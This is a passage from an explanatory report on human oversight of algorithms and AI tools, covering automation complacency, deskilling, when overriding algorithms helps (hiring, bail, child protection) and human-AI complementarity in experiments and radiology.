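Dell'Acqua hired 181 recruiters to assess 44 applications each for a software job, based only on mathematical ability. He built the applications from an international survey that had tested people's mathematics, so he knew the right answers. Recruiters learned how accurate their AI was, practised on the first 12 applications and earned a bonus for accuracy. The results below are estimates for the other 32 applications, adjusted for differences between recruiters, and leave out 19 recruiters who failed an attention check.

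| AI that the recruiter received | Recommendations followed | Correct decisions | Seconds per application |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 72.3% | 20 |
| Right about 75% of the time | 53% | 75.4% | 30 |
| Right about 85% of the time | 74% | 74.4% | 19 |
| Right more than 99% of the time | 85% | 84.8% | 19 |

Recruiters with the weaker of the two imperfect AIs were right one percentage point more often than those with the better one, but this gap could easily be due to chance (p = 0.52). On a ten-point scale that also counted how confident recruiters were, the gap was about 0.2 points and close to the usual threshold for statistical significance. There was a much clearer difference in time. Recruiters with the weaker AI spent longer on each application, while those with the better AI spent about as long as recruiters with no AI. So the weaker AI made people work harder, and there is little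 sign that the better AI made them less attentive.

In *Human-AI collaboration*, a critique of the experiment, Collins (2024) points out that recruiters with the better AI did worse than that AI would have done alone. This raises the separate question of when people should overrule a machine. He also notes that one group read that its AI had performed "very well" and made "a few" mistakes, while the other read that its AI had performed "well" and made "some". This wording may have affected recruiters more than the percentages did. Collins doubts that the difference in accuracy would replicate, but he is more optimistic about the differences in time and effort.

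In the model, a recruiter who makes the effort always finds the truth. But recruiters working alone in the experiment were right less often than even the weaker AI, so their extra attention could add little.

A common proposal for keeping people alert is to plant errors for them to find. Dell'Acqua's weaker AI gives a rough idea of what more frequent errors can do, although he did not plant any. Compared with the better AI, it increased the time people spent on each application by about 60 per cent and the share of correct decisions by at most a percentage point or so. Bainbridge had already warned that operators would lose trust in a computer that was made to fail more often. She mentioned an experiment in which a computer aid made performance worse, because the operator still made all the decisions and also had to check the aid.

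Employers can plant tests to check whether people are still watching a machine, without making the machine less reliable. For example, airport scanners can insert a fake image of a weapon into the X-ray of a real bag and then notify the screener that it was a test. These tests give people a reason to keep looking and let the employer see who has stopped. They will help less where the watcher would not recognise a real error.

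### Endoscopists without their AI

Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied how well experts perform on their own once they are used to help. During a colonoscopy, a doctor looks for adenomas, growths in the bowel that can turn into cancer. The detection rate is the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one. At the end of 2021, four centres in Poland introduced AI software that marks suspected growths on the screen. The centres used it only on some days, so the researchers could compare detection rates in examinations done without AI in the three months before the software arrived and the three months after.

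The unaided detection rate fell from 28.4 per cent of 795 examinations to 22.4 per cent of 648. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the fall runs from 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points, and the association remained after the researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex. Each of the 19 doctors had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies, and they averaged nearly 28 years of experience.

Budzyń and colleagues suggest that the doctors became less motivated, focused and responsible when they had to decide without AI. They cite an experiment in which doctors moved their eyes less during colonoscopy when using software that detects growths, and another in which doctors reading mammograms detected less when they expected computer support. If this explanation is right, the doctors' attention may have changed more than their ability. When discussing other possible causes, the researchers argue that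 the skills of such experienced doctors were unlikely to change much in a few months.

The study did not randomly assign doctors to use AI, and the centres changed in other ways. Poland suspended its national screening programme in January 2022, so the centres could take more patients from the waiting list. Total examinations, including those with AI, rose from 795 in the first period to 1,382 in the second. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI quoted by Science Media Centre Spain (2025), suggested that the heavier workload might explain the fall.

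The examinations with AI give some support to this suggestion. Their detection rate was 25.3 per cent, also below the 28.4 per cent the doctors achieved before they had any AI. An earlier analysis of 20 randomised trials had found that AI raised detection by about eight percentage points, so if AI had weakened only the doctors' unaided performance, the examinations with AI should probably have exceeded the old rate. Something else may therefore have lowered detection in both groups, although the difference between the aided examinations and the earlier ones was not statistically significant.

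Budzyń and colleagues instead suspect that trials have exaggerated the benefit of AI, because the doctors in the unaided group had already got used to it. They ask for randomised crossover trials, in which the same doctors would work both with and without AI, in a random order. Until researchers have run such trials, the Polish result is a reason to measure unaided performance regularly, but it is weak evidence that a few months of using AI can undo decades of practice.

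### Learning to code with AI

The Next Web's *Never-skilling* treats the risk that novices will never learn a skill as a more awkward problem for employers than the risk that experts will lose one, because it affects junior workers, whom employers are already hiring less often.

Shen and Tamkin (2026) tested this in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* with 52 programmers who knew Python but had never used Trio, a library for writing programs that do several things at once. They had 35 minutes to complete two tasks with Trio. Half, chosen at random, could ask an AI assistant that could write the complete solution. Everyone then took a quiz without AI on the ideas they had just used.

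The AI group scored 4.15 points lower on the 27-point quiz. That is about 15 per cent of the marks, though the paper gives 17 per cent. Chance alone would produce a difference that large, 0.74 standard deviations, about once in a hundred trials. The AI group was not significantly faster on average, although everyone in it finished both tasks and four people in the other group did not. The gap was largest on questions about finding and diagnosing errors. People without AI had run into more errors and had to fix them themselves, so they had practised the skill needed to check an AI's code.

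Scores within the AI group depended heavily on how people used the assistant.

| How the participant used the AI | People | Average minutes | Average quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write all the code | 4 | 19.5 | 39% |
| Began with questions, then handed over the coding | 4 | 22 | 35% |
| Had it find and fix the errors | 4 | 31 | 24% |
| Asked only about concepts | 7 | 22 | 65% |
| Asked for code with explanations | 3 | 24 | 68% |
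| Had it write code, then asked questions to understand it | 2 | 24 | 86% |

The people who asked for explanations may already have been more curious or more able, and the 86 per cent average is unreliable because it comes from only two people. But the difference between the top and bottom halves of the table is large, and the four people who had the AI write everything saved only a few minutes compared with those who asked about concepts.

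The trial lasted about an hour and tested people minutes after they had finished, so it cannot show whether the gap would persist after months in a job. An earlier pilot with 20 people found a larger gap in the same direction. The researchers have a connection with Anthropic, an AI company, though the result does not favour its products. Shen and Tamkin expect the loss to be greater with AI agents, which take a series of actions without waiting for instructions and so give the user less reason to think about the problem.

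Research in other subjects suggests that AI can weaken or strengthen people's skills, depending on how they use it. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) reviews a randomised trial with about a thousand secondary-school mathematics students. A basic GPT-4 tutor raised their scores on practice problems by 48 per cent, but in a later exam without AI they scored 17 per cent lower than students who had not used it. In another trial, 968 people practised empathic communication while an AI assessed and coached them. Their skill improved by 0.98 standard deviations on most of the measures, a large effect. People did the work and the AI checked it, which is the reverse of the arrangement in most automated workplaces.

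### Where the next checkers come from

Junior workers produce something today, and they also become the experienced workers of the future. Friebel, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Pyramids, Diamonds, and Oscillations*, put these two roles into an economic model. When junior workers have a full load of tasks, the number of senior workers changes from year to year like this:

seniors next year = (1 − d) × seniors + (1 − e) × q × juniors

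Here d is the share of seniors who leave each year, e is the share of juniors who leave, and q is the chance that a junior learns enough in a year to become a senior. Suppose that 10 per cent of seniors and 20 per cent of juniors leave, and that q is 25 per cent. An industry with 100 seniors then needs 50 juniors to replace the 10 seniors it loses each year. If it employs no juniors for three years, it will have about 73 seniors left.

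Juniors' chance to learn matters as much as their number. In the model, the industry needs 50 juniors, but it needs 100 if they let AI do the work and learn half as fast, and only 25 if AI helps them learn twice as fast. Juniors in the model learn only from the tasks they perform, so an employer that keeps them on the payroll but gives their tasks to software will not get the seniors it expects.

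Friebel and colleagues find that when AI simply makes workers more productive, firms may stop hiring juniors for a time, but the ratio of juniors to seniors eventually returns to its old level. Before then, a shortage of seniors can lead firms to hire many juniors, who later become a surplus of seniors, and firms cut junior hiring again. People who start their careers during a freeze become a "lost cohort" with few chances to learn. Only faster learning permanently reduces the number of juniors per senior.

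This is a theoretical model in which seniors do the same tasks as juniors, only faster, and don't supervise machines. But if checking an AI's work requires experience doing that work, the supply of competent checkers will depend on junior jobs in the same way.

The evidence on junior hiring is mixed. Friebel and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen that found a 16 per cent decline in early-career hiring in fields exposed to AI, while demand for senior workers held steady. In an August 2026 update, the three economists put employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the most exposed jobs 19 per cent below that of their peers. But Danish research found that firms adopting AI mostly reorganised tasks rather than cutting staff, even though early-career employment in the country declined. None of these figures measures whether the juniors who are hired are learning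 to check AI's work.

Future supervisors may not need every skill their predecessors had. Shen and Tamkin expect low-level code writing, such as remembering the syntax of functions, to matter less as AI coding tools spread. Their quiz tested whether people could read code, find errors and understand the ideas behind it. An employer could build those skills by giving juniors regular work without AI, or by setting the AI to coach them while they do the work themselves. Either would take time that the AI could have saved, and if the trained worker later moves to a competitor, the competitor gets much of the benefit. In the basic version of the model by Friebel and colleagues, any firm can hire trained seniors from outside, so no single firm has a reason to train enough of them for the whole industry.

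## What happens when people overrule an algorithm

A person overrides a machine by replacing its recommendation or action with a different one. Employers usually allow overrides because they hope people will catch the machine's mistakes. But people also overrule machines that are right, so the benefit depends on whether they correct mistakes more often than they introduce them.

### The arithmetic of overriding

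The following numbers are invented. Suppose a machine makes yes-or-no decisions and gets a share e of them wrong. A reviewer catches and corrects a share c of its errors, but also wrongly changes a share f of its correct decisions. After the review, the share of wrong decisions is

errors after review = e × (1 − c) + (1 − e) × f

Overriding therefore reduces errors only if

e × c > (1 − e) × f

The table shows how 1,000 decisions by three machines would change if a reviewer caught half of the machine's errors (c = 50%) and spoiled one correct decision in twenty (f = 5%).

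| Machine's error rate | Errors corrected | Errors introduced | Error rate after review | Share of overrides that were right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 100 | 40 | 14% | 71% |
| 9.1% | 45 | 45 | 9.1% | 50% |
| 2% | 10 | 49 | 5.9% | 17% |

The reviewer is equally skilled in all three rows. The best machine makes so few errors that the reviewer wrongly overrules more decisions than they correct, and the review nearly triples its error rate. Review reduces errors only when the machine's error rate is above f / (c + f), here about 9 per cent. An employer who keeps the same reviewer while the machine improves will eventually be paying for a review that adds errors.

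A reviewer who intervenes less can stay useful for longer as a machine improves. Someone who overrules it only in glaring cases might catch just 10 per cent of its errors but spoil only one in a thousand of its correct decisions. That reviewer would improve the results of any machine with an error rate above about 1 per cent, because the break-even point depends on the ratio of f, the share of correct decisions spoiled, to c, the share of errors caught.

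The inequality also assumes that all mistakes cost the same. If each error the reviewer catches would have cost K times as much as each one the reviewer introduces, the condition becomes K × e × c > (1 − e) × f. With the 2 per cent machine, the first reviewer is worth having if K is above 4.9. Some machine errors are expensive enough to meet that condition easily. Caro and Sáez de Tejada Cuenca, in *Believing in Analytics*, mention thousands of products that software priced at £0.01, which cost many small vendors up to £100,000. They also mention a textbook whose price reached $23 million, an error that a person with no knowledge of textbooks could have caught. One seller's program kept its price just below a rival's, while the rival's program kept its price about 27 per cent above the first seller's, so every round of adjustments pushed both prices up.

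In practice c and f will probably both fall as the machine improves, since people tend to check a reliable machine less.

### Hiring, stock and prices

Employers rarely know e, c or f, because measuring them requires finding the right answer in every case. Researchers have instead compared results where people override the algorithm more with results where they override it less.

*Discretion in Hiring* (Hoffman, Kahn and Li, 2018) studied 15 firms that introduced a test for applicants to low-skilled service jobs. The test rated applicants green, yellow or red, from best to worst, and managers could still hire whomever they liked. An earlier version of the paper reported that the firms introduced the test at different times across 131 locations, and that testing made new workers stay in the job about 15 per cent longer.

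Hoffman and colleagues counted an exception when, for example, a manager hired a yellow applicant while a green one who had also applied went without a job. Among managers with similar groups of applicants, those who made more exceptions ended up with hires who left sooner. Managers meet the applicants and may learn things that a test misses, but if they made exceptions only when they had learned something useful, the hires of those who made more exceptions should have been at least as good. Managers might have been accepting shorter service to get people who were better in other ways, but the researchers looked for this and thought it unlikely.

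The result is about managers who make many exceptions, so it doesn't show that a firm should forbid all exceptions. A manager who overrules the test twice a year for a good reason may still be improving on it. Workers might also quit sooner at some locations for reasons unrelated to hiring, and managers there might make more exceptions because they are desperate for staff.

An experiment can deal with that second difficulty, because the researcher controls who has the power to override. *Field Experiment on the Profit Implications of Merchants' Discretionary Power* (Kesavan and Kushwaha, 2020) reports one at a car parts retailer, where merchants could overrule the data-driven tool that managed the stock. Firms often allow this because merchants may know something missing from the data. The overrides lowered profits on average, and Kesavan and Kushwaha concluded that firms should reconsider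 how much of this power to give their managers.

At Zalando, a large European online retailer, algorithms price most products while managers monitor them and sometimes intervene. Huelden, Jascisens and colleagues ran two field experiments on these interventions and found that some improved the company's results while others damaged them. An algorithm could partly predict which interventions would help, so the company could in principle let software overrule the worst ones and still use what its managers knew.

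### Bail judges

In the United States, a judge decides whether a defendant goes free before trial, and in many places an algorithm predicts whether the defendant will miss court or commit another offence. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) examined these decisions in one US city, using data from October 2016 onwards. When judges overruled the algorithm, 90 per cent of them did worse than the algorithm would have, and most chose no better than at random.

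Overruling an algorithm at random helps only if the algorithm is wrong more than half the time. If a judge drew lots to decide which recommendations to overrule, right and wrong recommendations would be equally likely to be overruled, so c would equal f and the inequality would reduce to e > 1 − e.

The remaining 10 per cent of judges in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* beat the algorithm on both accuracy and fairness when they overruled it. An average over all the judges would have hidden this group. If a court barred all its judges from overruling the algorithm, its decisions would probably improve overall, but it would lose the better decisions these judges make when they overrule it.

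### Outcomes that nobody observes

These figures required new statistical methods because a court learns how a decision turned out only when the defendant is released. If a judge detains someone the algorithm would have released, nobody finds out whether that person would have come back to court, so a judge who overrules the algorithm only to detain people will never be seen to have overruled it wrongly.

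Even the visible outcomes can mislead. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that an algorithm gives each of 100 defendants a 40 per cent chance of missing court and recommends detaining them all. A judge releases 40 of them, and only 8 of those, or 20 per cent, miss court. The court's records would look the same under two different explanations. The judge may have picked out the safest 40, in which case 32 of the other 60 would have missed court and the algorithm was right about the group as a whole. Or the algorithm may have overstated everyone's risk, in which case the judge has jailed 60 people who were no more likely to miss court than the 40 who went free.

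Researchers can recover some of the missing information if similar cases go to judges with different habits. Suppose a strict judge releases 60 of 100 defendants and 6 of them miss court, while a lenient judge with a similar caseload releases 80 and 12 miss court. If the lenient judge released everyone the strict judge would have released, the extra 20 defendants account for the 6 extra absences, a rate of 30 per cent. Both judges detain the remaining 20 defendants, so nobody can observe how many of them would have missed court. Researchers have to estimate that number by extending the trend, and their conclusions depend on how accurate the estimate is.

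Firms have the same problem in hiring, because they never see how long a rejected applicant would have stayed. Hoffman and colleagues therefore compared how long different managers' hires stayed on average, instead of judging whether each exception was right.

### Aims that the algorithm does not score

People sometimes overrule an algorithm even though they accept its prediction. *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans* (Stevenson and Doleac, 2024) evaluates a risk score that Virginia judges received when sentencing people for felonies. In the 2019 version, Stevenson and Doleac found that the score led judges to give longer sentences to defendants with higher scores and shorter sentences to those with lower scores. But they found no robust evidence that this reduced reoffending, and judges appeared to use the scores less over time.

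Judges departed from the recommendations consistently, in particular by being lenient towards young defendants, who are more likely than older ones to reoffend. Youth raised a defendant's risk score, but it could also be a reason for a lighter sentence, because courts have traditionally regarded the young as less to blame for what they do. Stevenson and Doleac concluded that the judges probably had aims other than preventing reoffending, and that this was partly why the scores did not detectably improve public safety or reduce imprisonment.

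A researcher who judged these sentences only by reoffending would count many of them as wrong overrides and so overestimate f. Some aims that the test leaves out are worse than mercy, such as a manager's wish to hire a friend over a better applicant. Outcome data cannot show which aims a judge or manager ought to have. That choice belongs to whoever has the authority to set the goal of the work.

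Some of these aims concern the decision-maker's own position. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024) found in *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* that bail judges facing a competitive partisan election became much more likely to follow recommendations to detain high-risk defendants just before the vote. The judges returned to their usual practice soon afterwards, and the rate of pretrial misconduct hardly changed. They seem to have been responding to voters, since the algorithm had not changed.

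Following an algorithm's recommendation can also protect a person from blame. The economist Albright studied a natural experiment in which bail judges received algorithmic recommendations in some cases but not in others. A lenient recommendation raised the number of lenient decisions in marginal cases by 30 to 40 per cent. Albright's explanation is that a judge who releases a defendant on an algorithm's advice takes less of the blame if something goes wrong. If so, the algorithm can change decisions even when it gives the judge no new information, and a low rate of overrides doesn't prove that judges trust its predictions.

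### Hotline staff with the wrong scores

A software fault in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, let researchers study whether staff could spot an algorithm's errors. The county runs a hotline for reports of child abuse and neglect, and its staff decide which reports an investigator should follow up. In August 2016 the county introduced a tool that uses a family's public records to calculate a risk score from 1 to 20. If the score for the risk that a child will have to leave home is 18 or higher, the tool marks the report as a "mandatory screen-in". Despite the name, staff can still decide against an investigation if a supervisor approves.

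The fault made some database queries wrongly return zeros, so the tool displayed some incorrect scores. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, later calculated the correct scores and compared them with the decisions staff had made. Their data covered 11,802 referrals, and most of the errors were small.

The staff used the tool but did not follow it blindly. They investigated 58 per cent of the highest-risk referrals before it arrived and 71 per cent afterwards, while the overall rate of investigation did not change. Among referrals with a displayed score of 11 to 15, they investigated nearly 60 per cent of those that should have had a higher score and about 30 per cent of the others. Investigators then opened a case for more than half of the families they visited whose scores were too low, compared with 15 per cent of the others. When a referral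 should have carried the mandatory flag, staff were about equally likely to investigate it whatever score they saw, even if the displayed risk of removal was more than 12 points too low.

Scores that were too high caused more trouble. Staff clearly corrected for them only at the top of the scale, and even there they investigated 57 per cent of referrals with a mistaken mandatory flag, compared with 66 per cent of all referrals with a mandatory flag. Some of the families flagged by mistake may have needed an investigation for other reasons.

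De-Arteaga and colleagues convincingly explain why staff succeeded with low scores. The fault affected the information going into the score, but staff could still read the correct history in the original records. They had also heard the call. And they had learned the job before the tool existed, so they knew how to interpret the records without it.

This after-the-fact analysis of decisions in one office provides better evidence about c than about f. Staff and supervisors rejected about a third of the mandatory flags they saw. When they rejected a flag that the tool had calculated correctly, they may have had good reason or may have left a child in danger. The corrected score is only a prediction, so a decision that agrees with it can still be wrong.

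### Adding a score to a team's judgement

Hospital records can be used to check such decisions without relying on the child-protection agency's own choices. *Better Together?* (Grimon and Mills, 2025) used them in a randomised trial with 4,681 children in a large Colorado county between November 2020 and March 2022. Teams of about five social workers met each weekday morning to decide which families to investigate. For about half of the families, chosen at random, the team could look up a risk score after the report of the call was read aloud. The score was based mostly on the family's past contact with the agency and did not include the current allegation.

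Because of that omission, the teams had important information that the score did not reflect. Their training covered cases in which the score would be a poor guide. For example, state law requires an investigation when there is a clear allegation of sexual abuse, even if the child has no history and might therefore have a low score. A long history might give a child a high score, but the agency should not investigate if the new call describes nothing that legally counts as abuse or neglect.

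Access to the score reduced an index of six types of hospital visit associated with maltreatment by 0.05 standard deviations (p = 0.046). Hospital admissions for injuries fell by 21 per cent, from about 0.17 per child to 0.13, though chance alone would produce a change that large about 7 times in 100. The results are encouraging but not overwhelming. The researchers had specified the hospital outcomes in advance, but not how to combine them into an index.

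The teams achieved this by choosing better among children with similar scores, not by obeying the score. They investigated about 30 per cent of referrals with or without it, and having it did not lead them to investigate more of the children with high scores. Investigators found an injury in about 11 per cent of the children they visited when the team had access to the score, compared with 6 per cent otherwise. Children whom the teams decided not to investigate also had somewhat fewer worrying hospital visits later when the team had access to the score.

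Grimon and Mills think that the score saved teams effort in piecing together a family's history and left them more time to consider what had changed. The meeting notes support this. Teams with the score more often mentioned siblings and custody, and more often used words such as "new" and "prior". Nearly all the benefit came in complicated cases, such as those where the notes recorded uncertainty or the discussion lasted at least 15 minutes.

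The trial compared teams that had an algorithm with teams that did not. No group let the algorithm decide alone, because this would have been illegal and impractical, so the trial did not directly measure the value of letting people overrule the algorithm. Grimon and Mills estimate that the teams would have done better than the algorithm alone, but this depends on statistical assumptions that the random assignment cannot test.

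In a second trial, by contrast, supervisors did respond to high scores. Baron, Ghosh and Lombardo (2026), in *Predictive Risk Scores in the Public Sector*, randomly gave supervisors in Northampton County a risk score alongside the usual records, for 4,752 child referrals over 14 months. Children at the highest predicted risk received more services and more often entered foster care, while little changed for the others. Later reports of maltreatment fell, and the trial found no evidence that racial gaps widened. Later reports are a less reliable measure than hospital visits, because they depend on who sees the child and decides to call. In Colorado, later reports did not fall significantly even though the hospital measure improved.

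Algorithms may also have smaller effects in routine use. Haim and Vaithianathan (2026), in *Predictive Algorithms in the Frontlines of the Administrative State*, studied a county in the western United States where a technical limitation kept teams from seeing an algorithm's risk score in afternoon meetings, though they could see it in morning ones. In about 130,000 observations from 2020 to 2023, access to the score had no detectable effect on decisions about higher-risk referrals but made teams somewhat less likely to investigate low-risk ones. This effect was strongest in the early months, then faded, as the use of risk scores in Virginia had. Workers who have the right to ignore a score may gradually return to their old routines.

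A default recommendation may have a more lasting effect than a number. Rittenhouse, Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan (2026), in *Algorithms, Humans, and Racial Disparities in Child Protection Systems*, returned to Allegheny County, where the highest-risk referrals go to an investigator unless staff overrule the tool. Before the county introduced the tool, staff were 11 percentage points more likely to investigate a referral involving a Black child than one involving a White child. The tool reduced the gap by 3.3 points, mainly among the high-risk referrals to which the default applied. Unnecessary investigations and missed ones both became less common for both groups, if later removal from home is a good sign that an investigation was needed. But the child-protection system also makes the removal decisions, and these can be wrong. Vaithianathan also led the development of the tools in Allegheny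 County and Colorado, so independent replications would be valuable.

### What good overriders know

The strongest common feature of the successful cases is that people had relevant information the machine lacked. The Colorado teams knew about the current allegation. Allegheny's staff could see records that the faulty tool had misread. Angelova and colleagues found suggestive evidence that the best bail judges also made more use of relevant private information and were less likely to overreact to highly salient events.

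Such information can change the estimated risk considerably, but people can also misuse it. Suppose a score implies a 10 per cent chance that a child will come to harm, or odds of 1 to 9. The caller then describes something that is five times as common in reports about children who later come to harm as in reports about other children with the same score. The odds rise to 5 to 9, a chance of about 36 per cent. But if the caller only mentions that the agency has visited the family before, and the score already takes this into account, the chance is still 10 per cent, and a screener who raises it is counting the same evidence twice.

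Having more information than an algorithm is therefore not enough to overrule it well. Hiring managers meet applicants and judges see defendants in court, but most of the judges and many of the managers still made poor decisions when they overruled the algorithm. An interview, for example, leaves a vivid impression of an applicant's charm, which may have little to do with whether they will still be in the job a year later.

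People need to find out whether their overrides were right to learn which information is useful. Rittenhouse and colleagues report that Allegheny's screeners did not learn what happened to families after making a recommendation, whether or not anyone investigated. A screener could therefore make decisions there for ten years and almost never see how they turned out.

An employer could instead let only the reviewers who are best at overruling the machine do so, but identifying them takes a lot of data. If a reviewer's overrides are right 60 per cent of the time, the employer would need to know the outcome of roughly 200 of them before a standard statistical test could usually distinguish the reviewer's skill from chance. A reviewer who sensibly intervenes once a fortnight would take nearly eight years to make that many, and the employer would probably have replaced the software by then.

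Requiring a second person to approve overrides, as Allegheny County does for its highest-risk referrals, is easier to arrange. It discourages good overrides as well as bad ones, so it improves decisions only if it prevents enough bad ones to make up for the good ones it deters.

De-Arteaga and colleagues also ask whether screeners who start work after the tool was introduced will be as good at noticing its mistakes, since they may never have had to decide from the records alone.

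## When a person and a machine together beat either alone

The Colorado trial compared social workers who had a risk score with social workers who did not. A trial of that kind can show that a machine helps people, but not that people improve on the machine's results, because it has no group in which the machine works alone.

A person and a machine working together can be judged by two standards, which are easy to confuse. The lower standard is that the pair does better than the person would alone. The higher standard, called complementarity, is that the pair does better than either would alone. Suppose a clerk classifies 70 per cent of invoices correctly, a program 90 per cent, and the clerk with the program's help 85 per cent. The clerk has improved by 15 percentage points, but the firm would make fewer mistakes if the program did the job alone.

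The lower standard makes sense where the law requires a person to decide, or where nobody would trust the machine alone. But anyone who argues that people should keep the final decision because partnership produces the best work needs evidence that the person and machine together do better than either alone.

### Average results from experiments

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, looked for experiments that had measured the person alone, the AI alone and the two together. Out of 5,126 papers they found 74 that qualified, published between January 2020 and June 2023. These papers reported 106 experiments and 370 separate comparisons. To put accuracy, error and quality on one scale, the researchers used a measure called Hedges' g, which is roughly

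g = (average score of the pair − average score of the comparison group) / standard deviation of the scores

The human-machine pairs scored 0.64 standard deviations higher than people working alone (95 per cent confidence interval 0.53 to 0.74). If scores follow a normal distribution, the average pair did better than about 74 per cent of people working alone. But the pairs did worse than whichever was better alone, the person or the machine.

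| Pair compared with the better of the two | g | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| All comparisons | −0.23 | −0.39 to −0.07 |
| Decision tasks | −0.27 | −0.44 to −0.10 |
| Creation tasks | +0.19 | −0.09 to +0.48 |
| Person better alone | +0.46 | +0.28 to +0.66 |
| AI better alone | −0.54 | −0.71 to −0.37 |

People chose from a fixed set of options in decision tasks and produced something open-ended, such as a text or an image, in creation tasks. Only 34 comparisons involved creation, so the gain in those tasks could be due to chance, but the difference between the two kinds of task was statistically significant. Vaccaro and her co-authors suggest that creative work divides more naturally between a person and an AI. A person can supply the idea for a picture and leave the AI to fill in the routine detail. In most of the decision tasks, the AI and the person each made the whole decision,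 and the person then chose between the two answers.

The last two rows matter most for the question of who should be in charge. In more than 95 per cent of the systems, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output. With this arrangement, the pair did better than either alone when the person was the more able partner, but worse than the AI alone when the AI was more able.

The analysis leaves out tasks that neither the person nor the machine could do alone, where a pair might be most valuable. It also compares each pair with the higher of the two measured solo scores, which makes the test slightly too hard because luck will have raised some of those scores. Results varied enormously between experiments, so the average is a poor guide to any particular job.

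### Settling disagreements

One experiment in the analysis used the same design for several tasks, with an AI that was right 73 per cent of the time. People spotting fake hotel reviews were right 55 per cent of the time alone and 69 per cent with the AI, which was worse than the AI alone. People identifying birds in photographs were right 81 per cent of the time alone and 90 per cent with the AI, which was better than either alone.

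A little arithmetic helps to explain the difference. Suppose the person is right with probability h and the AI with probability a, and their errors are independent. Suppose also that the pair is right whenever both are right and wrong whenever both are wrong. Everything else depends on r, the share of the remaining cases that the person settles correctly:

pair's accuracy = h × a + r × [h × (1 − a) + a × (1 − h)]

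When only one of the two is right about a hotel review, it is the AI in 69 per cent of cases. To improve on the AI, a person therefore has to choose the right answer in more than 69 per cent of those cases. The pairs' overall accuracy, also 69 per cent, implies that people chose correctly in about 60 per cent of them. For birds, the person is right in 61 per cent of such cases, and the results imply that people chose correctly in about 86 per cent. Vaccaro and colleagues offer a similar explanation, that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to trust their own answer.

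Both tasks left plenty of room for a person and a machine together to beat either alone. A person who settled every disagreement about hotel reviews correctly would have raised the pair's accuracy to 88 per cent. A person's errors and a machine's are unlikely to be fully independent, since a blurred photograph is hard for both, and any overlap reduces the possible gain.

### The same question for generative AI

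Creation tasks looked promising in the 2024 analysis, so it recommended more research on generative AI, which produces text, images and code. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, have repeated the analysis using only experiments with generative AI. AI agents searched for the papers, read them and extracted the numbers. The October 2026 results cover 1,955 comparisons from 420 papers.

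Pairs of a person and an AI again did better than people alone (g = 0.53) but worse than whichever of the two did better alone (g = −0.35, confidence interval −0.52 to −0.18). The second figure comes from only 171 comparisons, because the other experiments didn't measure how well the AI did alone. More than nine-tenths of this evidence therefore can't show whether the person contributed anything.

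Pairs did better by both standards when the person and the AI handled different parts of the task. The 2024 analysis had found only three experiments that assigned the parts in advance, too few to tell whether doing so helped. Explanations from the AI had made no detectable difference in 2024, but were now associated with larger improvements over unaided people. These patterns come from comparing different experiments, so other differences between the experiments may explain them.

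The agents may also have missed papers or misread statistics. The researchers themselves checked only 30 papers at each stage, though a second agent built on a different family of models largely agreed with the first. The two analyses share almost no studies and collected them differently, so their agreement on the main result is some evidence for it.

### Radiologists and a chest X-ray program

Radiology is a good place to look for complementarity, because AI reads images well but radiologists often know things about the patient that are not in the image. In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) had 227 professional radiologists assess chest X-rays from 324 past patients. The radiologists sometimes also received an AI's estimate of the probability of each condition, the patient's clinical history, or both. The AI had learned from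 224,316 X-rays and used only the image.

Many chest conditions have no definitive test, so the researchers compared each assessment with the average judgement of five experienced chest specialists. By that standard, the AI alone was more accurate than 78 per cent of the radiologists. On a scale where guessing scores 0.5 and perfect accuracy scores 1, the AI scored 0.85, and a statistically ideal combination of the AI and a radiologist would have scored 0.88.

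The radiologists did not achieve that gain. Clinical history brought their assessments 4 per cent closer to the specialists' judgement, but the AI's predictions brought no improvement on average, even though the radiologists moved their estimates towards those predictions. They also took about 4 per cent longer with the AI.

The average conceals gains and losses that cancelled out. Predictions helped when the AI was confident that a condition was absent and did harm when the AI was unsure. Extra information should not make a perfect reasoner less accurate, so the radiologists must have combined it badly with what they knew. Agarwal and his co-authors described how they combined it with an equation:

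log(final odds) = b × log(strength of the AI's evidence) + d × log(radiologist's own odds)

The strength of the evidence is the number by which it should multiply the odds of disease. A perfect reasoner would have b and d both equal to 1, and would count the AI's evidence only for what it adds to the radiologist's own. In the version that best fitted the data, b was 0.26 and d was 0.88, so radiologists gave the AI too little weight, the opposite of automation bias. They also treated the AI's evidence as entirely new, even though they and the AI had looked at the same image.

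To see how the second mistake does harm, suppose a condition affects 10 per cent of patients and the AI puts one patient's risk at 30 per cent. Taken alone, that prediction multiplies the odds that the patient has the condition by about 3.9. But the radiologist has already seen a suspicious shadow and thinks the chance is 50 per cent. If the AI usually gives a much higher figure for shadows like this one, 30 per cent is reassuring, and the radiologist should lower the estimate. A radiologist who followed the fitted equation would instead raise it to 59 per cent. According to the researchers' model, the AI's prediction pushed radiologists in the wrong direction in 22.5 per cent of cases.

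In an interview with the MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy, Moehring suggested training people to combine evidence better, which might help them avoid this mistake. Moehring also suggested training the AI to focus on what people are not already looking at. This could mean accepting an AI that is less accurate alone but more useful to the people working with it.

Practice with a tool changes how radiologists use it. *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* (Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis, 2026) followed nearly 400 radiologists and more than 100,000 scans as a hospital system introduced an AI that looks for blood clots in the lungs. At first the radiologists rejected 30 per cent of the clots the AI reported, but by the second year they rejected 12 per cent. The number of scans each radiologist read per month nearly doubled, and patient mortality did not change. The radiologists may have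 learned when the AI was right, or they may have stopped checking. The steady mortality is mildly reassuring, but it would not reveal every missed clot.

### Giving each case to one party

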